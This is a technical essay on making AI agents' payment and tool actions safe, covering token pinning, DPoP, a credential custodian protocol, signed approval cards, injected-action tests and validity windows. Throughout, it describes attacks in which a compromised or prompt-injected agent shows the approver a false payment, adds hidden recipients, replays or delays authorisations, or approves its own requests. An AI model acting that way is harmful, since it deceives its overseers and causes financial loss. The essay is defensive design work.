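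An agent that pays bills is in the compiler's position because it has authority over A-12 and reads invoices from people who don't. A gateway can be in the same position if it uses its own bank credentials for any request that reaches it. Pinning helps because the gateway then acts only on an authorisation that names both the target and the party entitled to ask. MCP servers that relay requests to an outside service under one fixed client identity have a related problem. MCP requires them to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding that client's request to the outside authorisation server.

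### Audience restriction: pinning the service

A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a set of named fields, usually signed. One of the fields, `aud` (for "audience"), names the service for which the issuer intends the token. Campbell and colleagues standardised the way a client asks for a particular audience. For the running payment, it would work like this:

1. The client asks the authorisation server for a token and adds the parameter `resource=https://api.bank.example/companies/417/`.
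2. The authorisation server decides whether this client may use that service. If so, it puts the address, or an identifier it has assigned to that address, in `aud` and signs the token.
3. The bank verifies the signature and looks for its own identifier in `aud`. The payment processor would find the bank's identifier there and refuse the token.

A token can have several audiences, but Campbell and colleagues discourage this because any service that receives the token can use it at the others. Each permission also applies at every service, so a token that grants permission to pay and to read and is valid at two services allows both operations at both.

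Step 2 is the weak point because the standard recommends but doesn't require that the authorisation server restrict the audience, and the server may substitute a more general identifier. The draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) notes that the server also doesn't have to confirm to the client which service the token is for. A client can therefore ask for a pinned token and unknowingly get an unpinned one, so the receiving service has to refuse any token that doesn't name it.

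MCP requires that refusal. Under the July 2026 revision, clients must send the `resource` parameter even if the authorisation server doesn't support it. Servers must check that each token was issued specifically for them and must not pass it on to another service. If an MCP server needs to call the bank, it must get a separate token for the bank.

These rules apply only if a developer uses MCP's optional authorisation scheme. Servers that run as local programs and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead. The scheme pins only the service. Its tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, and its permissions are broad scopes such as `files:write`, which don't fix an amount or a payee.

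### DPoP: pinning the agent

In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues write that restricting a token's audience has been "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". They tie the token to its holder's key instead.

The client generates a key pair and signs its token request with the private key. The authorisation server issues a token tied to a hash of the public key. Each time the client uses the token, it must attach a new signed proof, which for the running payment would contain:

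```
jti:  k3Vd0mQ9sX2bR7Ty          (a unique identifier)
htm:  POST                      (the HTTP method)
htu:  https://api.bank.example/companies/417/payments
iat:  1796119325                (when the client made the proof)
ath:  the SHA-256 hash of the access token
```

The bank checks the signature, compares the method and address with those of the request, and checks that the proof is recent. It also checks that the hash matches the token and that the key is the one tied to the token. If the bank has given the client a nonce, the proof must include it. A dishonest service that receives the token and its proof can't use them elsewhere, because the proof contains the address.

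The proof doesn't cover the request body, the other headers or anything after the question mark in the address. In a typical payment interface, the amount and payee are in the body, so the same proof would be valid for 500.00 USD to S-88 and 5,000.00 USD to S-89 if both requests went to the same address. Fett and colleagues deliberately left the body out to keep the scheme simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. Encryption protects against someone listening on the network, but not against an agent that changes the payee before signing or a compromised proxy that decrypts the traffic on its way to the bank. The standard allows extra fields, so a designer could add the action's fingerprint to the proof and have the bank compare it with the body. The bank could then detect a change made by the proxy and, if it also had the approved fingerprint, one made by the agent.

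The client chooses the timestamp, so anyone who controls the client for a few minutes can prepare proofs with future dates and take them away to use later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to avoid the bank's audit controls. An unpredictable nonce from the server prevents this, because the client can't sign a nonce it hasn't received.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

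DPoP still leaves the agent with a token and some way of using the key. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SUDP* that an untrusted agent should have neither. The three roles in their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) are the *requester* (the agent), the *authorizer* (the approver) and the *custodian* (the gateway). The custodian stores the credentials in encrypted form but does not hold the key to decrypt them.

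1. The agent makes its normal call to the bank, with a reference number in place of the credential. The custodian converts the call into a canonical operation, *o*. This describes the action, who may redeem the approval, who may receive any exported secret, when the approval expires and how many uses it allows.
2. The custodian generates a random single-use value, *r*, and sends *o* and *r* to the approver's device.
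3. The device displays *o*. If the approver agrees, her passkey does two things at once. It signs β = H(tag ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, and it produces an unlocking key.
4. The device sends the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian, along with *o* and *r*, encrypted so that the agent can't read them.
5. The custodian marks *r* as used, even if a later check fails. It then checks the expiry time and redeemer, recomputes β from the operation it received and verifies the signature.
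6. The unlocking key opens the credential store. The custodian makes the call to the bank and returns only the result to the agent.

If anyone changes *o* after the approver has signed, β changes and step 5 fails. The signed operation also names the party that may redeem the approval, so the recipient's name is inside the protected message, as in Lowe's repair. The operation has no separate field for the agent that made the request. A company with several agents would have to name the requesting agent in the description of the action, particularly for approvals that allow repeated use.

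Yu and colleagues define seven security properties. The first four in the table are the minimum for solving the problem as they define it.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authorisation verifiability | Every action that runs traces back to the approver's decision |
| Operation binding | Only the approved operation runs |
| Use boundedness | Execution stays within the approved limits, such as expiry and number of uses |
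| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent doesn't reveal the credential |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the custodian's stored data doesn't reveal it |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory during an operation doesn't reveal it |
| Rotation forward secrecy | Secrets from one period don't expose those from another |

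Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP satisfies six of these properties under standard cryptographic assumptions, though forward secrecy also requires the bank to cancel old credentials when the company replaces them. The exception is runtime-memory confidentiality, which requires secure hardware. When the custodian opens the store, its contents are briefly in memory, and an attacker with access to that memory at that moment can read all of them. The design moves the risk from many agents to one component, which is worthwhile if that component is small and doesn't run a language model. The proofs are on paper, and Yu and colleagues leave machine checking to future work. Lowe's experience suggests it would be worth doing.

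SUDP's reported overhead is small. Over 100 runs, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. The test ran on one machine, with software imitating the passkey, so the figures exclude network delay and the time an approver needs to read the request, which is two minutes in the running example.

### What a thief of the agent's memory gains

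Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages for agents) that found exploitable, persistent credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%. A designer should expect some of what an agent holds to leak eventually. The consequences depend on the design and on whether the thief has a copy of the agent's memory or controls the running agent.

| Design | Thief with a copy of the agent's memory | Attacker controlling the running agent |
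|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Can do anything the token allows, from any machine, until it expires | The same |
| Key-bound token, key in the agent's memory | The same as with a bearer token, by using the stolen key | The same |
| Key-bound token, key in a security module | Can't use the token alone, but may find proofs prepared in advance | Can get the module to sign any request the token allows |
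| Custodian | Gets a reference number that carries no authority | Can propose actions to the approver and use any standing approvals |

Key binding helps against the thief in the second row only if the agent's own process can't read the key, and many agents run on ordinary servers with their keys in a file or an environment variable.

The table assumes that the token covers a range of actions. If a bearer token covers only the approved payment to S-88, a thief can make that payment and nothing else. For payments, binding the action therefore probably limits a thief more than binding the key. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway belongs in the last row when it executes its stored descriptor, because the agent has only a reference number.

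The custodian's protection also depends on what the bank sends back. If the result contains a new login token and the custodian passes it on, the agent has a reusable credential. Yu and colleagues let the scope of each approval determine what results may contain, so someone has to check what each service returns.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

Agents often divide a job among helpers. Suppose the approver has accepted a batch of three payments: 500.00 USD to S-88, 320.00 to S-91 and 75.00 to S-14. The main agent wants a helper to deal with S-88. If it copies the authorisation to the helper, the helper can make all three payments, and nobody can tell from the log which agent made each payment. If the authorisation names the main agent's key, the copy won't work for the helper, and a developer in a hurry may be tempted to copy the key too.

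The main agent should instead ask the gateway for a new, narrower authorisation. It would cover only the payment to S-88, name the helper's key and expire no later than the original. Its single use would count against the original's allowance, so the main agent could no longer make that payment itself. The gateway can enforce the narrower scope by refusing any new authorisation that is broader than the original in any field. It should also record the original's identifier with the new authorisation, so that cancelling the batch cancels the helper's authorisation too.

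Some token formats let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. A holder can restrict the payee or the expiry time this way, but limiting the number of uses requires a central count. Without one, the main agent could give two helpers a narrowed copy each, and each copy would allow one payment to S-88.

The OAuth standards support part of this. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a user grants access to both a calendar and a contacts list, and the client gets an access token for the calendar alone. The client also gets a refresh token, which remains tied to the full grant and can be exchanged for further access tokens. A main agent can give the calendar token to a helper but should keep the refresh token.

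With a custodian, the helper can propose the payment under its own identity, and there is no credential to copy. SUDP also has an export operation, which encrypts a secret for a recipient named in the approval. Yu and colleagues mention a specialised sub-agent as one possible recipient. That seems risky if the sub-agent runs on a language model, because it would have a reusable secret. By their own rule, anything a model's output can steer should be treated as untrusted.

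SUDP allows one agent to approve another's requests if the approving agent's authority ultimately comes from somewhere else, such as a person. But the approver signs with a passkey, which normally needs a person to unlock it. Yu and colleagues list an equivalent for agents as an open problem.

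## Showing the action and signing the approval

A fingerprint ties an authorisation to one set of payment details, but it doesn't prove that the approver saw those details. Suppose a compromised agent asks the gateway to pay 5,000.00 USD to S-89, but sends the approver a message describing a payment of 500.00 USD to S-88. When she agrees, the gateway hashes the call it received, so the fingerprint matches when the payment runs. The authorisation also correctly names S-89, the bank and the agent, so all the bindings hold and the company loses 5,000.00 USD.

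### The European rule for online payments

Banks had this problem long before AI agents did. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses it through *dynamic linking*. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and her authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. Article 4 adds that the bank may accept each code only once.

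Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer, from when it generates the code until she uses it. A valid code is therefore not enough if malware has changed the payee shown on her screen.

An approval step for agents could copy most of this, but the rule covers only two facts about a payment. For a batch, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. Suppose a batch pays 500.00 USD to S-88, 320.00 to S-91 and 75.00 to S-14. If the agent swapped the first two amounts, a fingerprint of the whole batch would change, but a code that fixed only the 895.00 total and the three payees would stay valid.

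The EU is now replacing the directive behind this regulation. The Council adopted the new texts on 29 October 2026 (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), and the law firm Dudkowiak expects them to apply from about 2028. The law firm Arthur Cox says the new rules don't allow customer authentication to depend solely on a smartphone. A European bank that has approvers sign on their phones would then have to offer an alternative.

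### How Agent Step-Up collects a signature

Kodathala and colleagues call their reference gateway Agent Step-Up. Its approver signs with a passkey, a private key that her device holds for one particular website. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys, the site sends the device a value called a *challenge* and the device signs it. For an ordinary login, the challenge is just a random number. Agent Step-Up uses it to carry a commitment to the action. By the time the approver is involved, the gateway has stored the descriptor Δ with its fingerprint *h* and given the agent a reference number. The agent never receives the card or the challenge. The approval then takes three steps:

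1. The approver opens the gateway's approval page on her phone. The page shows a card that the gateway has produced from the stored descriptor.
2. If she agrees, the page asks her passkey to sign the challenge *c*, and she unlocks it with her face or a PIN.
3. The gateway verifies the signature with her public key. It also checks that the signing request came from its own web address and that she unlocked the device. It keeps the signature as a receipt.

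When the agent returns with its reference number, the gateway runs the stored descriptor.

The challenge is:

```
c = SHA-256(JCS({
      approval_id:  id,
      digest:       h,
      grant_digest: g,
      nonce:        n,
      tag:          "ASU-APPROVAL-v2" }))
```

The tag marks the signature as an approval. The identifier (the agent's reference number) and the nonce tie the signature to this request. If the approver ticks "allow similar", the grant field, *g*, contains the fingerprint of the resulting grant, so her signature also covers the grant's limits. Otherwise, *g* is empty.

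The device signs some data of its own together with a hash of the browser's record of the request. This record contains *c* and the address of the requesting site. If someone changes 500.00 to 5,000.00, *h* changes, which changes *c* and therefore the hash of the record, so the signature no longer verifies. The custodian protocol SUDP similarly puts a hash of the operation into a passkey challenge.

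The signature can be trusted only if the approver registered the key herself. If she has no passkey yet, an agent could register one in her name and approve its own requests. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require a one-time token to register a person's first passkey, and they deliver it through a channel the agent can't read.

### What goes on the card

The card is a trusted display, which means that software outside the agent's influence produces it from the descriptor. For the running payment, it might look like this:

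```
PAY 500.00 USD   from "A-12"   to "S-88" (Harlow Paper)

Warnings: none

arg.amount     "500.00"   [amount]
arg.currency   "USD"      [currency]
arg.from       "A-12"     [account]
arg.invoice    "1047"     [text]
arg.to         "S-88"     [payee]

Explanation written by the agent, may be false   [show]
```

A hostile agent can choose the values shown on the card, although it can't write the card itself. Kodathala and colleagues follow six rules to limit what the agent can do with those values.

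| Rule | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|
| Every value has quotation marks and a type | Two different actions produce the same card |
| Invisible characters appear as visible codes, and the card shortens long values and adds a warning | The harmful part ends up off the screen |
| Argument names chosen by the agent appear only in a separate section, with a fixed prefix | An argument imitates one of the card's own labels |
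| The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, and the gateway checks whether each is new | The approver overlooks an extra recipient |
| A warning marks any command that contains program code | The approver takes the command for a simple one |
| The agent's explanation is closed by default and labelled as untrusted | The approver reads the explanation instead of the facts |

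The supplier's name in the title is an addition to their design. The identifier "S-88" is exact, but it means little to someone who pays two hundred suppliers. A name is easier to recognise, but may not identify one supplier. Kodathala and colleagues found that the sample card in Google's Agent Payments Protocol displayed a name chosen by the merchant, while the signed permission fixed the merchant's identifier, so two payees could look the same. It seems best to show both the name and the identifier, and to take the name from the supplier register. The card is also a good place to warn of recent changes to the supplier's bank details.

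Some current software shows much less. The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user to fill in a form, and developers can use this as an approval step. Kodathala and colleagues sent two payments through this step with different amounts and accounts, and the approval requests were identical. Under the protocol's specification, developers are supposed to handle sensitive requests outside such forms.

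### Signing without seeing

The passkey displays none of this. It receives a 32-byte challenge, and the phone typically shows only the name of the site and a prompt to unlock. The approver reads the card on a web page and has to trust that it matches the challenge. Someone who took over the gateway's page could show her the payment to S-88 and have her sign the challenge for a different payment. Her signature would prove that her device signed a particular fingerprint, but it would prove that she saw the matching card only if the page showed the correct one. Kodathala and colleagues list a page that shows the correct card among the assumptions of their formal proofs, along with safe registration and an approver who decides from the card instead of the agent's text.

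The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows what can happen when an approval page displays the wrong action. Bybit kept part of its funds in a wallet that needed signatures from several members of staff. They prepared transactions in a web interface supplied by another company, Safe, and signed them on hardware devices. Attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the interface. It then showed the signers a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets but sent their devices a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices displayed technical data that the signers couldn't readily interpret, and the signers approved the transaction. The attackers took about 1.5 billion dollars, in a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea.

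Every signature was valid, and the blockchain executed exactly what the signers had signed. Requiring several signers added little because they all relied on the same interface. They also had separate devices with their own screens, but the screens didn't describe the transaction in terms a person could check.

A gateway that serves its own approval page is in the position Safe was in. The European Commission's regulation requires precautions when authentication runs on a general-purpose device such as a phone, including a separate secure environment and checks that nobody has altered the software. These precautions help if the phone is compromised but do little if the server sends a false page. For very large payments, a company could use a second program, from another supplier and on another machine, to decode the descriptor and display its own card. A smaller page is also easier to review,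 and Agent Step-Up's has 610 lines.

### Testing cards on simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured the value of the card by running nine versions of the same gateway that differed only in the protections they left out. They took 609 pairs of tasks from the AgentDojo test suite, each with a user's task and an injected one the user never asked for. Just before the last important call of the user's task, the agent requested the injected action and described it as the one the user was expecting. The researchers judged success from a mock record of payments and messages, ignoring the agent's report.

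The approver was a program. In its most careful form, it compared everything on the screen with what the user's task required. When the agent wrote the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded (95% interval 42% to 65%), and the rate was the same with a one-time code. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded (0% to 11%), all through actions that the policy allowed without approval. Kodathala and colleagues say this approver is better than any person, so 3% is a best case.

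A less careful program read only the title, recipients, amount and warnings, and missed differences at rates the researchers chose. In a separate set of scripted attacks, forged descriptions fooled it every time when the agent wrote the card, and 10% of the time with the trusted card. When the agent described its actions honestly, the program let through 20% of the AgentDojo attacks if it was shown only the payee and amount, compared with 6% if it was shown the full card. Payee and amount are the two facts that European banks must show. They describe a bank transfer fairly well, but an email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient.

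The trusted card did not help a program that accepted the agent's explanation whenever one was visible. The success rate was 0.54 with either card, and removing the explanation reduced it to 0.05 (0.01 to 0.13). There is a good case for leaving the explanation out for routine payments, because the approver can decide from the payee, amount and invoice. The explanation may be more useful for an unusual action whose purpose isn't obvious from its details.

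#### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a language model approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. Each model judged every request four times in each of three views: the agent's description, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the trusted card without the explanation. This produced 6,120 decisions.

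The models refused 30% of the attacks when they had only the description and 98% when they had the card. The worst model improved from 13% to 90%. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a second recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when they had the description and refused it when they had the card.

The low figure for descriptions mostly reflects what the descriptions left out, rather than how gullible the models are. A truthful-looking description of an email to the boss contains nothing suspicious to catch. Some descriptions were identical for an attack and a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart. When a description included a suspicious web address, the models caught it 96% of the time.

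The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description instead. Most of these refusals were caused by the test materials, which used placeholder text in place of real reports and messages. The models gave this as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the success against attacks, since the models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

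The explanation misled the program that relied on what the agent said, but it didn't mislead the models when they also had the card. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

#### The second device

Kodathala and colleagues also tried showing the same trusted card on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature. The results matched the full design in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The other three differed because this version didn't offer the "allow similar" option. That option helped the program that read the main fields, but it worsened results for one that often approved without reading, because a single approval then also covered later actions.

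The second device added no measurable benefit. The design made that result nearly certain, because the experiments never compromised the display on the agent's machine. Malware controlling that machine could change the card or press the button itself. The phone also holds the signing key, which matters if the company later has to prove an approval to someone else.

A phone helps only while it stays independent of the computer. In 2012, the Eurograbber malware infected both the computers and the phones of 30,000 customers of European banks that sent payment details and codes by text message. It stole more than 36 million euros from them.

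### What people notice

None of these experiments included a person. Research on online banking gives some idea of how people check a payment, though under different conditions. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examines a method in which banks send the payment details and a code to the customer's phone. Participants made payments at a simulated bank and copied each code from a text message to the computer. Some of the messages showed a different account number from the one they had meant to pay.

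Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers* reports that the participants missed a change of five or more digits in 21% of cases and a change of one digit in 61%. Two approvers checking independently would both miss a one-digit change about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61), and probably more often if each relied on the other.

For comparison, the less careful program in the Agent Step-Up trials had a 5% chance of missing a plainly different email domain and a 20% chance of missing a changed name before the @. People may well do worse than the program, although account numbers are harder to compare than email addresses and nobody stood to lose real money at a simulated bank.

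A later experiment used the authentication method participants already used with their own bank. During each participant's second transfer, the researchers replaced the payee's account number and showed the false number on the confirmation page. Many participants checked their device against that page instead of the original invoice, and a majority didn't verify the transfer at all. Participants with a technical background and experience of several authentication methods were less likely to be fooled.

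An approver needs to check the card against the invoice itself, from a source the agent can't edit, rather than against the agent's chat message. A permitted action can also break a rule she set earlier and has half forgotten. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends repeating the user's original restriction word for word beside the exact action, with one statement of the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones.

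It is better still if she doesn't have to compare digits. An account number with one wrong digit will almost always be new to the company, so the gateway can look up the number and, if it is new, put "first payment to this account" at the top of the card. This only works if the warning is rare enough that she still reads it.

### Shell commands and web pages

A payment tool with a closed schema is an easy case because the gateway can interpret each argument. When a coding agent runs a shell command or a browser agent clicks a button, the gateway first has to determine what the action would do.

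*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the goal *consent integrity* and defines it by four conditions. A trusted program must generate the description of the action from the action itself. The description must include every fact that matters for security. The description and the approver's answer must travel through a channel in which the agent can neither display anything nor give the answer itself. Only the described action may run under her consent.

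No program can satisfy the second condition for every shell command, since a command may start a compiled program whose behaviour nobody can determine from the outside. Weng proposes a weaker version in which the trusted program marks as uninspectable anything it can't classify, and asks the approver. He built the command analyser and the check that the approved command is the one that runs, but he assumed that the secure channel existed and didn't test any approvers.

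Weng's analyser gave no warning for 10.0% of 1,330 documented ways of misusing ordinary Unix programs. It identified a specific danger in 405 cases, about 30%, and marked the other 60% as uninspectable. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable. This warning was more common on normal commands than on harmful ones, so an approver could learn very little from it. The main cause was a short list of trusted programs, since 83.4% of the normal commands were marked uninspectable only because their program wasn't on it. A longer list would reduce the warnings, but every harmful command that got no warning used a program already on the list. A company whose agents need only twenty commands could avoid much of this problem by writing a schema for each.

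*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for web pages. A button labelled "Save draft" may send money, so the browser ignores the label and reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form behind it. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where the page can't draw, with "Deny" as the most prominent choice. Unlike the Agent Step-Up card, it also shows whether the recipient and amount came from the user's instruction or from the page. When the browser submits the form, it checks the main details again and stops if they have changed.

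The 293 trials tested five models on 13 kinds of attack and 11 legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% when the approver saw only the button's label, and 0% with the card. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any approval step.

The approver was again a program, and with the card it refused every action that the browser had marked as high risk. A browser that blocked those actions automatically would have scored the same. The zero is therefore good evidence that the risk rules recognised these attacks, but not that anybody would understand the card. The 72% suggests that an approval step adds almost nothing when the page can choose the words.

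| | Agent Step-Up | Verifiable Action Card | Consent integrity prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Tool calls | Forms and buttons on web pages | Shell commands |
| Where the approver sees it | Her phone | The browser's own frame, on the same machine | A secure channel that the design assumes |
| Approver's signature | Passkey | None | None |
| Protection against later changes | The gateway runs the stored descriptor | The browser rechecks the type of action, destination, recipient and amount | The program compares a hash of the whole action |
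| Approvers in the tests | Programs and language models | A program | None |

The browser's final check leaves out other fields, so the text of a message could change after approval. Agent Step-Up avoids this because its fingerprint covers every argument.

Confirming values one at a time creates a larger gap. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory with a gate that shows the user an exact value, its source and the original instruction. Once the user confirms a value for a tool, the agent may reuse it with that tool. The confirmation isn't tied to the task, the time or the other arguments. An approver might confirm the values for a payment of 500.00 USD to S-88 and, a week later, for one of 5,000.00 USD to S-91. The agent could then pay 5,000.00 USD to S-88 without asking, although she has never seen that payment.

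## Choosing how long the authorisation stays valid

In the running example, the approver took two minutes to agree to the payment, and the gateway took another five seconds to make it. A setting such as "approvals last ten minutes" does not distinguish between these two waits. There are separate limits on how long the agent's request may wait for the approver and how long the resulting authorisation may wait for the gateway to act on it. The validity window is the second limit.

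For the payment to S-88, ten minutes and sixty seconds would be reasonable:

```
10:00:00   agent requests the payment    request stays open until 10:10:00
10:02:00   approver agrees               authorisation is valid until 10:03:00
10:02:05   gateway pays
```

Ten minutes gives an approver time to notice the request on her phone, find the invoice and compare the account numbers. The wait carries little risk because nothing can run until she decides. Once she approves, only software has to act, and an agent that checks for an answer every few seconds needs far less than a minute, even with a retry or two. A longer window after approval mainly gives a thief more time to use the authorisation, or a colleague more time to pay the invoice by hand. Both figures are judgements, and a company should adjust them once it has logs of how long approvers and agents take.

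Current proposals for agents differ on whether one validity window should cover both the wait for approval and the wait for execution. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) uses one window for both. In its example, the request goes out at 17:21:05, the approver signs at 17:24:40, the payment goes through at 17:25:02 and the window closes at 17:36:05. The authorisation still has 11 minutes left when the gateway uses it. An approver who signed at 17:35:55 would leave the agent only ten seconds to act. If the company extended the window to eight hours for slow approvers, a quick approval would stay usable for almost eight hours.

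*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) recommends that the signed token expire no more than 120 seconds after the approver's device issues it. The device chooses the expiry but is the least trusted component in the design, so whoever checks the token must set their own maximum validity period and refuse any token that exceeds it.

### Checking at the moment of execution

Suppose the agent presents its authorisation at 10:02:50, while the bank's interface is down. The gateway finds the authorisation valid and queues the payment. When the interface comes back at 14:00, a worker program sends the queued payment to S-88, four hours after the approval and possibly after somebody has already paid by hand.

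The worker itself has to check the expiry immediately before it sends the payment, in the same step that marks the authorisation as used. An earlier check, when the request is queued, is useful for rejecting expired requests early but can't replace this one. Schrock requires the verifier's current time to fall within the window, and doesn't count a check made without a clock as permission to execute.

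The bank may also queue payments, so the gateway should send a deadline with each payment if the bank's interface accepts one. Otherwise the window controls only when the payment leaves the gateway.

### Issue time, not-before and expiry

JSON Web Tokens have a standard field for each of the three times. The running authorisation would contain:

```
iat:  1796119320    (10:02:00, when the gateway issued it)
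nbf:  1796119320    (10:02:00, the earliest moment of use)
exp:  1796119380    (10:03:00, the end of the window)
```

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) makes the expiry, issue and not-before times optional, so a token that never expires is still well formed. A gateway therefore has to refuse any authorisation without an expiry time. The issue time doesn't restrict anything by itself, but the gateway can use it to work out a token's age. The not-before time is useful when someone approves a payment on Friday for Monday at 09:00. The window should then open on Monday, so that the agent can't pay early.

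Designs also differ on whether a token is still valid at the exact time in `exp`. Under Jones's definition it is not, whereas Thallapelly still accepts it. This hardly matters for security, but it can make two implementations give different results in testing.

### Tolerance for clock error

When the bank checks an authorisation that the gateway issued, it compares the gateway's times with its own clock. If the bank's clock is slightly slow, a new authorisation seems to come from the future. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Implementer’s Guide* to FAPI 2.0, a security profile for high-risk interfaces such as banking, a difference of a few hundred milliseconds can be enough for a server to reject a token. Verifiers therefore usually allow a tolerance, *T*, at both ends:

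```
accept if   nbf − T  ≤  current time  <  exp + T
```

With a clock tolerance of *T*, an authorisation with a life of *L* can remain usable for *L* + 2*T*. Suppose *T* is 60 seconds and the bank's clock is 60 seconds behind the gateway's. The bank's clock reaches the expiry time of 10:03:00 a minute late, and the bank then accepts the authorisation for another minute.

| Tolerance | Longest real life of a 60-second authorisation |
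|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 minutes |

The first row assumes that the clocks agree exactly. This always holds for a gateway that issues and checks its own authorisations, because it uses only one clock.

The five minutes in the last row come from Kerberos, a network login system developed at MIT in the 1980s. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) gives five minutes as an example of an allowable difference between clocks, and applies the tolerance to both the start and the end of a ticket. *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift* (Davis, Geer and Ts'o, 1996) explains that a server can't tell whether a message came from a user with a slow clock or is an old one replayed by an attacker, so tolerating slow clocks also gives attackers more time. Davis, Geer and Ts'o thought five minutes generous but not unreasonable, although time services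 could already keep clocks much closer together. A five-minute tolerance makes little difference to a login that lasts all day, but it would make a sixty-second authorisation last up to eleven times as long as intended.

Later guidance is mostly stricter. Jones suggests a leeway of no more than a few minutes. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting a DPoP proof, which the client signs for each request, for only seconds or minutes after its creation. FAPI 2.0 requires authorisation servers to accept tokens dated up to 10 seconds in the future and to reject those dated more than 60 seconds in the future. Thallapelly suggests a leeway of 5 seconds for issue times and none after expiry. Five seconds should be plenty for a gateway and a bank that both synchronise their clocks.

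### Gong's result: a fast clock postpones the window

A sender's fast clock causes a different problem, which Li Gong described in 1992. *Timestamps and authentication protocols* (Mitchell, 2005) calls it the postdated message or "suppress replay" attack.

Suppose the approver's phone writes the times into the authorisation, and its clock is 20 minutes fast. She approves at 10:02:00, but the phone records 10:22:00 and an expiry of 10:23:00. A hostile agent that carries the authorisation to the bank can hold it back. At 10:15 somebody in accounts pays the invoice by hand. At 10:22 the agent presents the authorisation. The bank has never seen it and it appears to be new, so S-88 receives a second payment.

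Correcting the phone's clock at 10:10 would not help, because the signed authorisation would still contain the wrong times. A maximum lifetime would not help either, because those times are exactly sixty seconds apart. The bank would have rejected the authorisation at 10:02 because its times were still in the future, but the agent did not present it then.

Mitchell considers the attack very difficult to deal with when a protocol relies on timestamps, although he expects it to matter only in some circumstances. It is unlikely to matter when two machines are setting up a session, but it matters for a payment, because an approver who agreed to pay at 10:02 may have changed her mind by 10:22. A contributor to the FAPI discussion *clock sync and FAPI2 baseline* worried that a wider window lets someone who intercepts a token hold it longer before using it.

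### Using a challenge in place of a shared clock

The gateway can avoid relying on the approver's phone clock by using its own clock for both time limits. It records when it sends the challenge for the phone to sign, and accepts the signature only if it arrives within ten minutes. The authorisation's sixty-second validity period starts when the signature arrives.

The usual objection to nonces is that they require extra messages and storage. According to *Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems*, a timestamped request needs only one round trip, whereas a client that needs a nonce must first ask for it, and the server may have to remember the latest nonce for every client. Neuman and Stubblebine (1993), in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, argue that timestamps are necessary when one credential has to support repeated authentication without a new request each time. Neither argument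 has much force for a single-use approval. The gateway already has to send the approver a card and store the request, so it can include a nonce with almost no extra traffic or storage.

If the bank does the final checking, the challenge has to come from the bank, which adds a round trip. Fett and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer round trips because the client may use one nonce for several requests, provided the server still rejects repeated proof identifiers. The server puts its own time inside the nonce and compares that time with its current time when the nonce comes back, so errors in the client's clock don't affect the result.

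A challenge also helps a machine that has just restarted and can't rely on its own clock. Davis and colleagues describe how an attacker could replay the previous day's traffic to such a machine and have it accept an old key as new. They propose that the machine get a trustworthy time from a single challenge exchange at startup and use ordinary timestamps after that. A gateway could run the same exchange before it accepts its first authorisation.

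### How long to remember used nonces

The gateway must store a used nonce for as long as it might still accept the authorisation that contains it. Mitchell gives the general rule for timestamped messages. If clocks differ by at most *T* and messages take at most *D* to arrive, a recipient whose clock reads *t* accepts timestamps from *t* − *T* − *D* to *t* + *T*. It must keep a hash of every accepted message whose timestamp is within that range. For an authorisation, the permitted lifetime takes the place of *D*.

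Take a busy gateway that handles 200 authorisations a second, each with a life of 300 seconds and a tolerance of 60 seconds after expiry:

```
200 × (300 + 60) = 72,000 entries
```

Each entry holds a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte expiry time, so the entries take up just under 3 megabytes before database overhead. If the gateway also accepts authorisations dated up to 60 seconds ahead, it has to keep some entries for 420 seconds, and the worst case is 84,000 entries. A one-day lifetime would require more than 17 million entries, or about 700 megabytes, which is still manageable. Storage is therefore a weak reason for choosing a short window compared with the risk of late use.

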